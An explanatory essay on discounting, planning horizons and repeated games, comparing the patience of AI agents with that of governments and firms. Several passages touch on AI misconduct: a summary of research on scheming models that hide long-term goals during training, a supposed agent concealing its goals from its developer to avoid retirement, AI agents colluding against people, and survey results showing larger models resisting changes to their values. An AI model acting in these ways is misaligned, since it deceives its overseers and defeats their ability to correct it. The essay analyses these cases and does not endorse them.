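# Discount factors and planning horizons of AI agents in repeated games, bargaining and shared-resource games

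## Discounting, planning horizons and the games in which they matter

Game theory describes situations in which each player's result depends on what the others do. Many of these situations continue over time, as when two firms share a market for decades or fleets return to the same fishing ground every spring. A player's conduct in such games depends on how much it values later payoffs and how far ahead it can predict them. AI agents may come to differ in both respects from the human institutions they deal with, such as governments and companies. If the AI agents are more patient, they might win better bargains, cooperate more easily, or put off a conflict until they are strong enough to win it.

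Economists and political scientists developed most of the relevant theory for people, firms and states. Except where an author applies it to AI agents directly, it extends to them only by inference. That inference assumes little about the agents. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, points out that players in such models need not be rational or even conscious, and can be bacteria or organisations that follow standard procedures. Calling an AI agent patient in this sense describes the trade-offs in its choices and implies nothing about whether it has an inner life.

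### Putting a weight on later payoffs

The *discount factor*, written δ, is the weight a player gives to a payoff that arrives one period later. It lies between 0 and 1, and a player with a higher δ is more patient. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period counts for 9 now, and the same payoff two periods away counts for 8.1.

A player with discount factor δ who receives 1 in every period forever values the whole stream at 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). Slantchev's (2004) lecture notes, *Game Theory*, give a short proof. If z is the sum, multiplying every term by δ removes just the leading 1, so z − δz = 1. The stream is worth 10 at δ = 0.9 and 2 at δ = 0.5. Theorists often multiply such a sum by 1 − δ to get an average per period, which they can compare with the payoff from a single round.

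1/(1 − δ) is also a rough *effective horizon*, the number of periods that matter to the player. It is rough because the weights on later periods shrink gradually and never reach zero. At δ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 periods, but about 37% of the total weight falls on periods after the hundredth.

Axelrod gives two reasons for discounting future payoffs. Players tend to value a payoff less the later it comes, and there is always some chance that they will not meet again, because one of them moves away, dies or goes bankrupt. The *continuation probability* is the chance that the game goes on for another round, and it weights future payoffs exactly as a discount factor does. If it is 0.9 after every round, the third round takes place with probability 0.81, and the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum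 game* (2026) calls the "effective game length". *Evolutionary games on graphs* combines both reasons in a single discount factor, δ = (1 − p)/(1 + r), where p is the chance that the game ends after any given period and r is the interest rate per period. With 4% interest and a 5% chance of ending, δ is 0.95/1.04, or about 0.913.

The players may not know these numbers precisely. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) looks for strategies that don't depend on an exact discount rate, partly because players are often unsure how long their dealings will last.

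### Rates, and the effect of speed

A discount factor means little until one knows how long the period is. The *discount rate*, r, expresses the same preference per unit of time, and for periods of length Δ the two are linked by

δ = e^(−rΔ).

In the numerical examples that follow, an AI agent discounts at 1% a year and a human institution at 4%. With periods of one year, their discount factors are about 0.990 and 0.961, and their effective horizons about 100 years and 25 years. A payoff of 100 due in fifty years is worth about 61 today to the AI agent and about 14 to the institution. Both rates are round numbers chosen to simplify the arithmetic, not estimates of the rates real AI systems and institutions show.

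Now add a third player in a great hurry, one that discounts at 50% a year, and let all of them meet more often.

| Yearly discount rate | δ, one round a year | δ, one a month | δ, one a week | δ, one a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (AI agent) | 0.99005 | 0.99917 | 0.99981 | 0.99997 |
| 4% (human institution) | 0.96079 | 0.99667 | 0.99923 | 0.99989 |
| 50% (hurried player) | 0.60653 | 0.95919 | 0.99043 | 0.99863 |

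The hurried player, if it meets its partner once a week, has the same discount factor per round as the AI agent that meets its partner once a year. The hurried player's preferences are unchanged and its horizon is still about two years (1/r), but those two years now contain about a hundred rounds. AI agents that deal with each other every few seconds would therefore have a δ per round very close to 1, whatever their yearly rate. The difference between yearly rates of 1% and 4% matters mainly in slow games, such as treaties and long investments. Bargaining is an exception because the ratio between the two bargainers' discount rates can still matter however short the periods become.

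More frequent interaction helps cooperation only to the extent that players can observe what the others do. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Informational Requirements for Cooperation*, studied players who observe each other through noisy signals. In one of their examples, two players meet every Δ units of time, and evidence about each player's conduct arrives at random, at a fixed average rate per unit of time. Halving Δ doubles the number of rounds within a player's horizon but also halves the information each round yields, and the two effects cancel. The upper limit they derive on how often a player cooperates therefore depends on the discount rate r and on how clearly the signals distinguish cooperation from cheating, but not on Δ. By the same reasoning, two AI agents that exchange offers every second would gain little from their speed if evidence of whether each kept its word built up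 only over months.

A player's patience does not depend on r alone, because the player may expect to be removed before the game ends. Its *replacement hazard*, λ, is the yearly rate at which someone may remove, retire or replace it. Both sides face the same continuation probability, but each player has its own replacement hazard. A player that values nothing after its own removal discounts at r + λ. If the AI agent with an r of 1% faces a λ of 50%, which gives it an average life of two years, it discounts at 51%. Its yearly δ falls from 0.990 to 0.600, making it far less patient than the institution. If it cares about its successor's payoffs as much as its own, it has no reason to add λ.

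All of this assumes that a year's delay reduces a payoff's value by the same proportion whenever the delay comes. People often put extra weight on the present, which economists call *present bias*. The usual way to model it adds a second parameter β between 0 and 1, as *A Coalitional Great Fish War Model with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Alderborn and Marín-Solano, 2025) does. A payoff now has weight 1, and payoffs one, two and three periods away have weights βδ, βδ² and βδ³. Setting β = 1 gives ordinary discounting.

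Present bias makes a player change its mind. With a yearly δ of 0.961 and a β of 0.7, a player choosing today between 100 in ten years and 110 in eleven plans to wait, because β reduces both payoffs equally and 110 × 0.961 is about 106. Ten years later, the 100 is available at once and the 110 is worth only 0.7 × 0.961 × 110, or about 74, so the player takes the 100. A player that foresees this has to plan around its own later choices much as it plans around an opponent's, and Alderborn and Marín-Solano solve their model on that basis.

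### Valuing the future and foreseeing it

Patience is how much a player values what it foresees, and the *planning horizon* is how many steps ahead it actually reasons. A player can have a lot of one and little of the other. A village that values its grandchildren's catch almost as highly as its own may still overfish without realising it, because it can forecast the fish stock only one season ahead. A fleet owner who has an excellent model of the stock, but will sell the boats in the autumn and does not care what happens afterwards, overfishes knowing what will follow. A better forecast would change the village's behaviour but not the owner's.

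In the literature on shared resources, a *farsighted* player considers how its present action changes the future state, such as the number of fish left, while a *myopic* player does not. The labels describe conduct, and myopic conduct can have causes other than ignorance or indifference. In *The impact of foresight in a transboundary pollution game*, by Benchekroun and Martín-Herrán, the myopic countries know how pollution accumulates, but they emit as much as an unregulated market would because their governments lack the power or the will to regulate. Alderborn and Marín-Solano make a similar distinction for poor countries, which may neglect the future because their present needs are so pressing or because they lack the means to manage problems they foresee. An AI agent with a long planning horizon but no authority to act on its plans would also look myopic to an observer.

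Benchekroun and Martín-Herrán note that "farsighted" has another meaning in coalition theory, where it describes a player that anticipates how others will join or leave a coalition in response to its own decision to join or leave. The word does not have that meaning here.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

A *repeated game* is the same game played many times by players who remember the earlier rounds. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect, and Axelrod's payoffs, with A's listed first, are these:

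| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so two self-interested players who meet once get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than mutual cooperation, because each player would average only 2.5 per round.

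In a repeated game, a player can also make its next move depend on what the other has just done. Axelrod writes that the future can "cast a shadow back upon the present", and the *shadow of the future* has become the common name for the influence of expected later rounds on current play. At δ = 0.9, cooperating forever is worth 30 to each player and defecting forever is worth 10, so the extra 2 points from a single defection may not justify putting later cooperation at risk. The folk theorem is one formal statement of this idea. Under it, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it.

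The prospect of future rounds no longer sustains cooperation if everyone knows which round is the last. Both players defect in that round because there is no future cooperation to protect. Both can foresee this in the round before, so cooperating there would earn them nothing and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Researchers are therefore interested in games with no fixed end, in which there is always some chance of another round.

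### A fishery with two fleets

In the prisoner's dilemma every round offers the same payoffs as the last, whatever the players did before. A fishery is different, because today's catch reduces the stock that breeds. A *differential game* is a game in continuous time in which the players' actions change a shared stock. For fish stock x, natural growth g(x) and catches h₁ and h₂, the stock changes at the rate

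dx/dt = g(x) − h₁ − h₂,

and each player chooses its catches over time so as to make the discounted sum of its own benefits as large as possible. Pollution has the same structure with a harmful stock: emissions add to it and natural decay reduces it.

The discrete-time counterpart is a *dynamic game*. Levhari and Mirman published the best-known fishing version, the great fish war, in 1980, and Alderborn and Marín-Solano build on it. If the stock at the start of a season is x and the fleets take c₁ and c₂, next season's stock is (x − c₁ − c₂)^α, where α lies between 0 and 1 and a low α means that fish recover quickly. Without fishing, the stock settles at 1. If α is 0.5 and the stock starts at 1, it grows back to about 0.77 when each fleet takes 0.2, but only to about 0.45 when each takes 0.4. A fleet that holds back gives up part of its own catch, but shares the resulting larger stock with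 its rival. How much it holds back depends on its discount factor and on how much of the remaining fish it expects the rival to take.

### What counts as an equilibrium

A *strategy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of play, including histories the player never expects to see. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. Ali (2011), in *Notes for Economics 200c*, explains why this condition is too weak for games that unfold over time. It requires players' choices to be optimal only along the path that play actually takes, so it allows threats that no player would carry out.

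*Subgame-perfect equilibrium* closes that gap by requiring the strategies to be best replies to each other after every possible history. In an example from Slantchev, both players follow the rule "cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever". If they are patient enough, neither gains by departing from it, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Now suppose that B has just defected. A will defect from here on, but B's rule depends only on A's record, which is clean so far, so it prescribes cooperation in the next round. B would get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so B does better to break the rule. If the rule is instead to defect for ever after *any* defection, including one's own, both players expect defection after a lapse and reply to it with defection. The pair is then subgame perfect if both are patient enough.

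Ali's notes include the one-shot deviation principle, which makes it manageable to check every history even when there are infinitely many. By this principle, a set of strategies is subgame perfect exactly when no player can gain, after any history, by departing from its strategy once and then returning to it.

Analysts of fisheries and pollution mostly use a narrower concept, the *Markov-perfect equilibrium*, which is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which actions depend only on the current state, such as the remaining stock. In the great fish war, each fleet takes a fixed fraction of the current stock, regardless of who overfished last year. This restriction rules out punishment for past conduct, which is what supports cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. That game has no changing stock for actions to depend on, so its only Markov-perfect equilibrium is defection in every round,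 however patient the players are. In a Markov-perfect fishery, patience affects a player's catch through the value the player places on the stock it leaves behind.

Subgame perfection rules out empty promises as well as empty threats, which matters for whether a patient player would postpone a conflict. A *commitment problem* arises when a deal would benefit both sides but one of them will later have reason to break it. Suppose a player that expects to be much stronger in ten years offers to keep sharing the gains as it does today. If nothing can hold the player to this offer, the other side has to judge it by what the player will want once it is stronger, even if the offer is sincere.

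## How patient AI agents and human institutions are

An AI agent with a yearly discount rate of 1% is more patient than a human institution with a rate of 4%, but these rates are assumptions. The evidence on whether real AI agents are more patient than human institutions is mixed and mostly indirect. It comes from how developers train the systems, how language models choose between money now and money later, and how long a model stays in service.

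### The discount parameter in training

In *reinforcement learning*, a developer lets a system act, rewards the results, and adjusts the system so that it earns more. Training runs in *episodes*, such as one game of chess or one attempt at a programming task. The quantity that training tries to raise is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps of the episode. The discount parameter γ has the same place in this sum as δ has in a repeated game.

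If a task has no end, a discount factor γ below 1 keeps the sum of rewards finite and often makes learning more stable. If a task does end, the sum is finite anyway, and discounting can distort what the system learns. Suppose a language model writes a program one word fragment at a time and receives a reward of 1 at the end if the program works. With γ = 0.999, a working program of 500 steps is worth about 0.61 at the start and one of 2,000 steps about 0.14, so training would push the model towards short programs even where the task needs a long one. With γ = 1, both are worth 1. Developers who care about the result and not the number of steps therefore often set γ at or near 1.

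The discount factor γ applies per step, not per year, so even a value close to 1 can mean a short horizon in real time. At one step per second, a γ of 0.999 gives an effective horizon of 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes. Even with γ = 1, the sum includes only rewards up to the last step. A model that writes a program therefore receives its full reward when the program passes its tests, even if the program fails a month later.

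The discount factor γ is a setting in the training procedure and does not describe the trained model. Training favours whatever behaviour scores well, and quite different motives can produce the same behaviour. Similarly, a firm that pays its sales staff by quarterly sales will pay two people the same if they sell the same amount, even if one thinks about customers ten years ahead and the other thinks only about this week.

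### Goals that reach past the episode

An AI agent needs beyond-episode goals to be patient over years. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines these as goals with a longer time horizon than the one training actively pushes the model to optimise over. Carlsmith suggests that training might instil them by accident, without their helping the model to score well, or because they do help. A model that wants influence later has a reason to earn high reward now if it believes that doing so will give it, or other AIs, more power. Carlsmith's concern is that such a model would only pretend to share its developers' aims.

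AI models may acquire long-term goals by accident, because goals do not normally have a time limit. A model rewarded for writing working programs may come to value working programs in general, including next year's. To value only those in the current episode, it would have to learn an extra restriction, which few training tasks test for. Developers may also want models to have some concern for later consequences. Good medical advice takes account of the patient's health next year, so a model that has learned to give it may have learned to care about next year, at least on the patient's behalf.

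However, training gives no direct support to goals that extend beyond an episode, because nothing that happens afterwards can raise the reward within it. When these goals conflict with reward, training works against them, because a model that gives up reward now for something later scores lower than one that does not. This pressure fails only if the model recognises that it is in training and holds back from pursuing these goals, which already requires a fairly sophisticated agent. It is also unclear why training would arrive at long-term goals as a roundabout motive for earning reward, since a model that simply wants reward within the episode would score just as well without any long-range plan.

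These arguments don't settle the matter, and the balance between them may shift as developers train on longer tasks. Training on week-long episodes directly shapes how an agent weighs consequences within that week, but how it weighs consequences over the following ten years still depends on how that training happens to generalise.

### Choosing between money now and money later

Researchers have also tried to measure patience directly, with the method economists use on people. They offer a choice between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later, and look for the point where the choice changes. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) explains that such pairs are used because they separate preference from effort, attention and planning.

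Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered language models a choice between $1,000 immediately and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a curve to the model's choices to estimate the delayed sum at which it was indifferent between the two offers. If a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $1,250 in a year, the weight on a payoff one year away is 1,000/1,250, or 0.8. They then compared *exponential* and *hyperbolic* discounting as descriptions of these weights. A constant δ produces exponential discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, which is the usual finding for people, the weights fall steeply at first and then flatten.

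GPT-4o's weights closely followed a hyperbolic curve, and across models the hyperbolic fit improved with scale while the exponential fit got worse. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on future value, but the shape of the curve alone does not support that conclusion. If a hyperbolic and an exponential discounter both give a payoff one month away a weight of 0.9, they give a payoff five years away weights of 0.13 and 0.002 respectively. The hyperbolic discounter is much more patient than the exponential one, but an institution that discounts at 4% a year would give the same five-year payoff a weight of 0.82. A hyperbolic discounter is also prone to the changes of mind that present bias produces. Mazeika and colleagues left models without consistent curves out of the main analysis, so their result describes only the models that behaved as if they had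 a discount curve.

How patient a hyperbolic discounter is depends on the number k in the formula

V = A/(1 + kD),

where V is the present value of an amount A due in D days. A smaller k means more patience. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model has a k of 0.002 and a person a k of 0.013. A payment of 100 due in 180 days is then worth about 74 to the model and about 30 to the person.

An institution that discounts at 4% a year would value the same payment at 98. In this invented example, the model is more patient than the person but less patient than the institution. So a finding that a model is more patient than people would not show that it is more patient than a government or a bank.

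*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) casts doubt on whether a single k or δ describes most models. The experimenters varied the later reward (roughly $25, $55 or $85) and the delay, and told the model to weigh the payoff of waiting against the time. A consistent discounter chooses the later reward more often as the premium for waiting rises, and less often as the delay grows. Most models, including several that reason at length before answering, did not show this pattern. When the experimenters steered models towards sadness, the pattern still did not appear consistently, and it was often weaker in small Qwen and Olmo models than in Llama models. A discount rate fitted to such answers would not reliably predict the model's answer to the next question.

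It is also unclear whose preferences the answers express. In a transcript from *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), an experimenter asked a model how it had chosen between 20 cents in four weeks and an earlier sum that fell in steps from 20 cents to 13. The model replied that it had no preferences and no use for money, and that it had estimated where a typical person would switch. A model's explanation is weak evidence of how it produced an output. But imitation would account for the hyperbolic curves, since training text contains a great deal about human impatience, including the research on it.

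*EconEvals* (2025) avoids part of this problem by asking the model to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 immediately and another sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. If a model's answers are consistent enough, they yield an implied yearly interest rate and a reliability score. In a second test, the prompt states the user's interest rate and the model has to follow it. For example, at 5% a year with continuous compounding, the model should take any offer above about $105 in a year or $128 in five years. This test may be more relevant to an AI agent that works for somebody else, because such an agent should discount at its principal's rate.

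Such answers are a poor guide to what an agent would do with something at stake, because the models neither receive the money nor wait for it. The answers can also depend on how the question is asked. Mazeika and colleagues report that a model may deny, when asked directly, a preference that appears clearly across its forced choices (their example concerns the value of lives in different countries). Repeated games test patience somewhat more directly, because a model's moves affect later rounds.

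### Long tasks and patience

AI agents have improved rapidly at long tasks, but this does not show that they have become more patient. The best-known measure of this improvement is the *50% time horizon* from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. A model that completes a task that would take a human ten hours has kept many steps in order and recovered from its own errors. This is relevant to its planning horizon, but not to whether it would give up anything today for a benefit next year. In the fishery, a model with a long time horizon could forecast the stock better than the village does and still disregard next year's catch, like the owner who sells the boats in the autumn.

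METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. This is a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The estimates also depend a good deal on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

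The time horizon is an imperfect measure even of planning, because a model can fail a long task for lack of technical knowledge. A 16-hour task is also short compared with the life of a fishery or a treaty, and an agent may complete it without having to predict how another player will respond over ten years.

### The rates human institutions use

Governments publish the discount rates their analysts should use. Britain's appear in the Green Book, the Treasury's guidance on appraising public projects. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* set the rate for projects of up to thirty years at 3.5% after inflation. The University of York (2026) reports that the Chancellor confirmed a cut to 3% in the 2026 Budget, the first significant change to the Treasury's discounting rules in 25 years.

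The review behind that decision, by Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, shows how little of such a rate is impatience. The old 3.5% was the sum of three parts:

- 0.5% for pure time preference, which is impatience in the strict sense
- 2% for economic growth, because an extra pound means less to people who will be richer
- 1% for the risk of catastrophe

Freeman and Groom left pure time preference at 0.5%. They lowered expected growth from 2% to 1.5% a year, multiplied it by 1.25, and subtracted half a percentage point for the chance of severe economic disasters. The resulting discount rate is 0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5, or 1.875%. They rounded this to 2% after comparing it with market yields, surveys and foreign practice, then added 1 percentage point for the risk of a typical project. They recommend the resulting 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% for years 31 to 75,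 and 2.25% for years 76 to 125. At these rates, £100 due in fifty years is worth about £25 today.

A player's payoffs in a game already measure how much it values each outcome, so its discount factor should not include the allowance for growing richer. It should include pure time preference, as well as the risk of catastrophe if a catastrophe would end the game. On the old Green Book figures, this gives a discount rate of between 0.5% and 1.5% a year. A government that acted on those figures would be about as patient as the AI agent with an r of 1%, and possibly more patient.

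American guidance has been less stable, changing twice in about fourteen months. Circular A-4, the federal instructions for assessing regulations, long used two discount rates, 7% for effects on investment and 3% for effects on consumption. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the November 2023 revision set a default of 2%, up from 1.7% in the draft. According to Cordes (2026), a peer reviewer of the draft, the government rescinded the new circular in January 2025. The executive order, as quoted in EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, directed officials to reinstate the 2003 version. A benefit of $100 in thirty years is worth about $13 today at 7%, $41 at 3% and $55 at 2%.

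Companies are usually less patient. A *hurdle rate* is the expected return a company requires before it will invest in a project. In a survey of large American companies that Poterba and Summers published in 1995, the average was about 12% after inflation. The figure is old, and it reflects allowances for risk and for the optimism of whoever proposes the project as well as impatience, but it is well above any official rate.

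Official discount rates also influence appraisals more than they influence politicians' decisions. Members of the US House of Representatives face election every two years, American presidents serve four-year terms, and a British parliament lasts at most five years. An officeholder who expects to serve four more years on average has a replacement hazard of about 25% a year. If they care about nothing after leaving office, adding this hazard to a 4% discount rate gives an effective rate of about 29%.

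### Retirement as a source of impatience

AI models stay in service for a short time by comparison. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026, after 22 months. It retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2026, about a year after release. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in the same month, 21 months after launch, but kept it available to developers at the time.

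An average life of 22 months corresponds to a replacement hazard λ of about 55% a year. If the AI agent with an r of 1% values nothing after its retirement, it discounts the future at about 56% a year.

| Player or rule | Yearly rate | Value today of 100 due in five years |
|---|---|---|
| UK Green Book, pure time preference only | 0.5% | 98 |
| AI agent that values its successors' payoffs fully | 1% | 95 |
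| US Circular A-4, 2023 revision | 2% | 90 |
| UK Green Book, headline rate after the 2026 Budget | 3% | 86 |
| Human institution in the examples | 4% | 82 |
| US Circular A-4, higher rate of the 2003 version | 7% | 70 |
| Average hurdle rate, Poterba and Summers | 12% | 55 |
| Officeholder who cares only about the present tenure | 29% | 23 |
| AI agent that values nothing after retirement | 56% | 6 |

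The two AI agents in the table have the same r and differ only in what they value after retirement. Intermediate cases are easy to work out. Let w be the weight, from 0 to 1, that an agent gives to payoffs after its own retirement. A stream of 1 a year for ever is then worth

w/r + (1 − w)/(r + λ).

With r = 0.01 and λ = 0.55, this comes to about 1.8 when w is 0 and 100 when w is 1. The institution, discounting at 4%, values the same stream at 25. The agent matches the institution when w is about 0.24, meaning it cares about the world after its retirement roughly a quarter as much as about its own period of service. Below that weight, the agent is less patient than the institution, which would affect its share in bargaining and the timing of any conflict.

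A constant hazard of retirement is a simplification, because developers normally announce retirements in advance. An agent that knows its retirement date and values nothing after it is like a player who knows which round is last.

Developers' preservation policies could lower the hazard. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences about future models, but did not promise to act on them. For a model whose goals include its own later activity, storing the weights lowers the hazard only if someone is likely to run the model again. Claude 3 Opus remained available to paying subscribers after its formal retirement. A model whose goals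 instead concern some state of the world, such as the survival of a forest, has no reason to add λ.

There is a little evidence on whether models value their successors. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare outcomes in which an AI spreads copies of itself or of similar systems. Models moderately favoured these outcomes, and the preference did not clearly grow or shrink with scale. In another test, larger models were less willing to accept future changes to their own values. If models acted as they answered, they would give weight to a successor that shared their values and much less to one that developers had trained differently. They may not act that way, since these too are answers about imagined situations, and Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

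### Which player to measure

All these calculations assume that the player is clearly defined. A single running copy of a model, often called an *instance*, may exist for only one conversation. If it cared only about the time in which it exists, it would give no weight to next week. The underlying model runs as many instances at once and lasts for months or years. A line of models can last much longer, but it behaves as one patient player only if each version wants roughly what the next one will want. A new version with different aims is like a new government that inherits its predecessor's treaties.

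When a shipping firm uses an AI agent to negotiate its contracts, the firm keeps the proceeds and remains a player in the game even if it replaces the agent. If the agent follows instructions, it discounts future payoffs at the rate the firm sets, which would be 12% for a firm with a 12% hurdle rate. Retiring the underlying model then matters little, provided that the next model receives the same instructions and the records of earlier dealings. Such an agent could even be more patient than the executives it replaces, because it has no bonus to earn before it leaves.

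An agent that pursued its own long-range goals against its developer's wishes would be a separate player from the firm, with its own r and its own expected risk of replacement. It would have to expect the developer to retire it on discovering those goals, so its λ would depend partly on how well it could hide them.

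## How patience supports cooperation in repeated games

Two players can sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if the future cooperation they would lose by defecting is worth more than the immediate gain. The payoffs are T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. In Axelrod's version these are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose both players follow *grim trigger*, which means cooperating until either player defects and then defecting forever.

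A player that keeps cooperating gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ). A player that defects gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

and multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With Axelrod's payoffs, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7. No other strategy can lower the threshold for constant cooperation, because a player can always get at least P per round by defecting, so permanent defection is the harshest possible punishment.

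This threshold is low. With one round a year, it equals a yearly discount rate of about 69%, so even two AI agents that value nothing after retirement and discount at 56% would meet it. The difference between rates of 1% and 4% matters only when a single betrayal is very profitable. Suppose either side could seize a jointly owned asset, so T rises to 100 and S falls to −100 while R and P stay at 3 and 1. The threshold is then 97/99, or about 0.980. Two AI agents with a yearly δ of 0.990 could sustain cooperation, but two institutions with a δ of 0.961 could not.

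### The folk theorem

Patient players can sustain many outcomes besides constant cooperation. Friedman proved in 1971 that they can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than it gets in an equilibrium of the one-round game. They do this by threatening to play that equilibrium forever if anyone deviates. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) showed that a player's payoff need only exceed its *minmax*, the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium payoff and the minmax are both 1. In other games, the minmax can be lower than the equilibrium payoff. For example, a firm may earn nothing if its rival floods the market, which is less than it would earn under ordinary competition.

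The folk theorem requires a discount factor δ close enough to 1. Its standard form also assumes that every player has the same δ and sees exactly what the others did. If there are three or more players, their interests must also not be too closely aligned.

The strategies in the proof must give players a reason to carry out punishments that hurt them too. Suppose A, B and C have settled on a pattern of play and A breaks it. B and C hold A to its minmax payoff for enough rounds to cancel its gain. Play then moves to a reward phase, in which all three earn more than their minmax payoffs. If B shirks its part in the punishment, B becomes the next target, so a patient B accepts a few bad rounds to reach the reward phase. The proof needs the condition on interests because, if all three players' payoffs always rose and fell together, the group could not reward B and C without also rewarding A.

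In the prisoner's dilemma, a temporary return to mutual defection can serve as the punishment. With Axelrod's payoffs, cheating gains 2 and each later round of mutual defection costs the cheat 2, so n rounds of punishment are enough if

δ + δ² + … + δⁿ ≥ 1.

Two rounds of punishment are enough to deter defection if δ is at least 0.62, and three are enough if it is at least 0.54. More patient players can therefore use shorter punishments, which is valuable when they sometimes punish by mistake.

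### Why patience does not guarantee cooperation

Raising δ adds equilibria without removing the bad ones. Permanent defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma at every δ, because a player that expects the other to always defect can do no better than to defect too.

Greater patience can also make exploitation stable. Suppose that A always cooperates while B alternates between cooperating and defecting, and that any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection. A averages about 1.5 a round and B about 4. A accepts this because permanent defection would give it only 1 a round. The arrangement is an equilibrium only if δ is at least about 0.84, because a less patient A would defect when B cooperates. If δ is between 0.5 and 0.84, the players could sustain equal cooperation but not this unequal arrangement.

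Cooperation between the players may also harm everyone else. Two firms that keep prices high are cooperating with each other at their customers' expense, and the threat of a price war deters each from undercutting the other, just as grim trigger deters defection. If patience helped AI agents keep agreements with people, it would equally help them collude with each other against people.

Theorists have studied reputation as one way to narrow the range of possible outcomes. It can help a patient player that meets a series of short-sighted partners. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (Li and Pei, 2021) models partners who think the patient player may be a type that always takes one particular action, such as supplying good quality. By imitating that type, the patient player can secure nearly the payoff it would get from a binding commitment to the action. Its behavior is harder to predict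 than its payoff, because in some equilibria it takes the action only part of the time.

In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) pooled data from many experiments and found that people cooperate more when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but that this alone does not lead most of them to cooperate. The risk that the partner will defect explains much of the shortfall. These results contradict the assumption, often made by economists, that players will find an equilibrium that is good for all of them.

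### Cooperating with an uncertain partner

The threshold of 0.5 assumes that each player is sure the other will follow grim trigger. Suppose instead that a player thinks its partner equally likely to follow grim trigger or to defect always. At δ = 0.6, its own two options are worth the same:

| | Partner follows grim trigger | Partner always defects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow grim trigger | 7.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
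| Always defect | 6.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

Above 0.6, grim trigger is the better choice under even odds, and game theorists then call cooperation *risk dominant*. The general condition is

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

The payoff S did not affect the earlier threshold, but it matters here because a cooperator may meet a defector. Two AI agents that value nothing after retirement, and so have a yearly δ of 0.57, fall between the two thresholds if they play once a year. They could sustain cooperation if they trusted each other, but each would do better to defect if it thought the other was equally likely to cooperate or defect.

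Dal Bó and Fréchette also use a finer measure, the minimum chance of meeting a cooperator that makes cooperating worthwhile. At δ = 0.9, a player that tries cooperation loses 1 if the partner always defects and gains 16 if the partner follows grim trigger, so the minimum is 1 in 17, or about 6%. At δ = 0.55, it is 69%. For players that meet once a year, it is about 2% for the institution that discounts at 4% and 0.5% for the AI agent that discounts at 1%. Both minimums are low enough that either player should be willing to try cooperating, so the AI agent's extra patience makes little difference.

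### Experiments with people

Experimenters can't make a laboratory game last forever, so they end it at random. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had 390 students play prisoner's dilemmas for money. In half the sessions, a four-sided die rolled after each round determined whether the game continued. The students cooperated about 9% of the time when there was only one round, 27% when the chance of another round was 1/2, and 38% when it was 3/4.

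People might cooperate more in longer games simply because there are more rounds, regardless of what they expect in the future. To rule this out, Dal Bó also ran games with a known number of rounds, equal to the average length of the games that ended at random. In the first round, 46% of people cooperated when the chance of continuing was 3/4, against 35% when they knew there would be exactly four rounds. By the fourth round, cooperation had fallen to 35% and 11%.

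Dal Bó also compared two sets of payoffs with thresholds of about 0.45 and 0.54, so a continuation probability of 0.5 was high enough to support cooperation under the first set but not the second. Mutual cooperation was uncommon even above the threshold, at 19% of rounds, compared with 3% below it.

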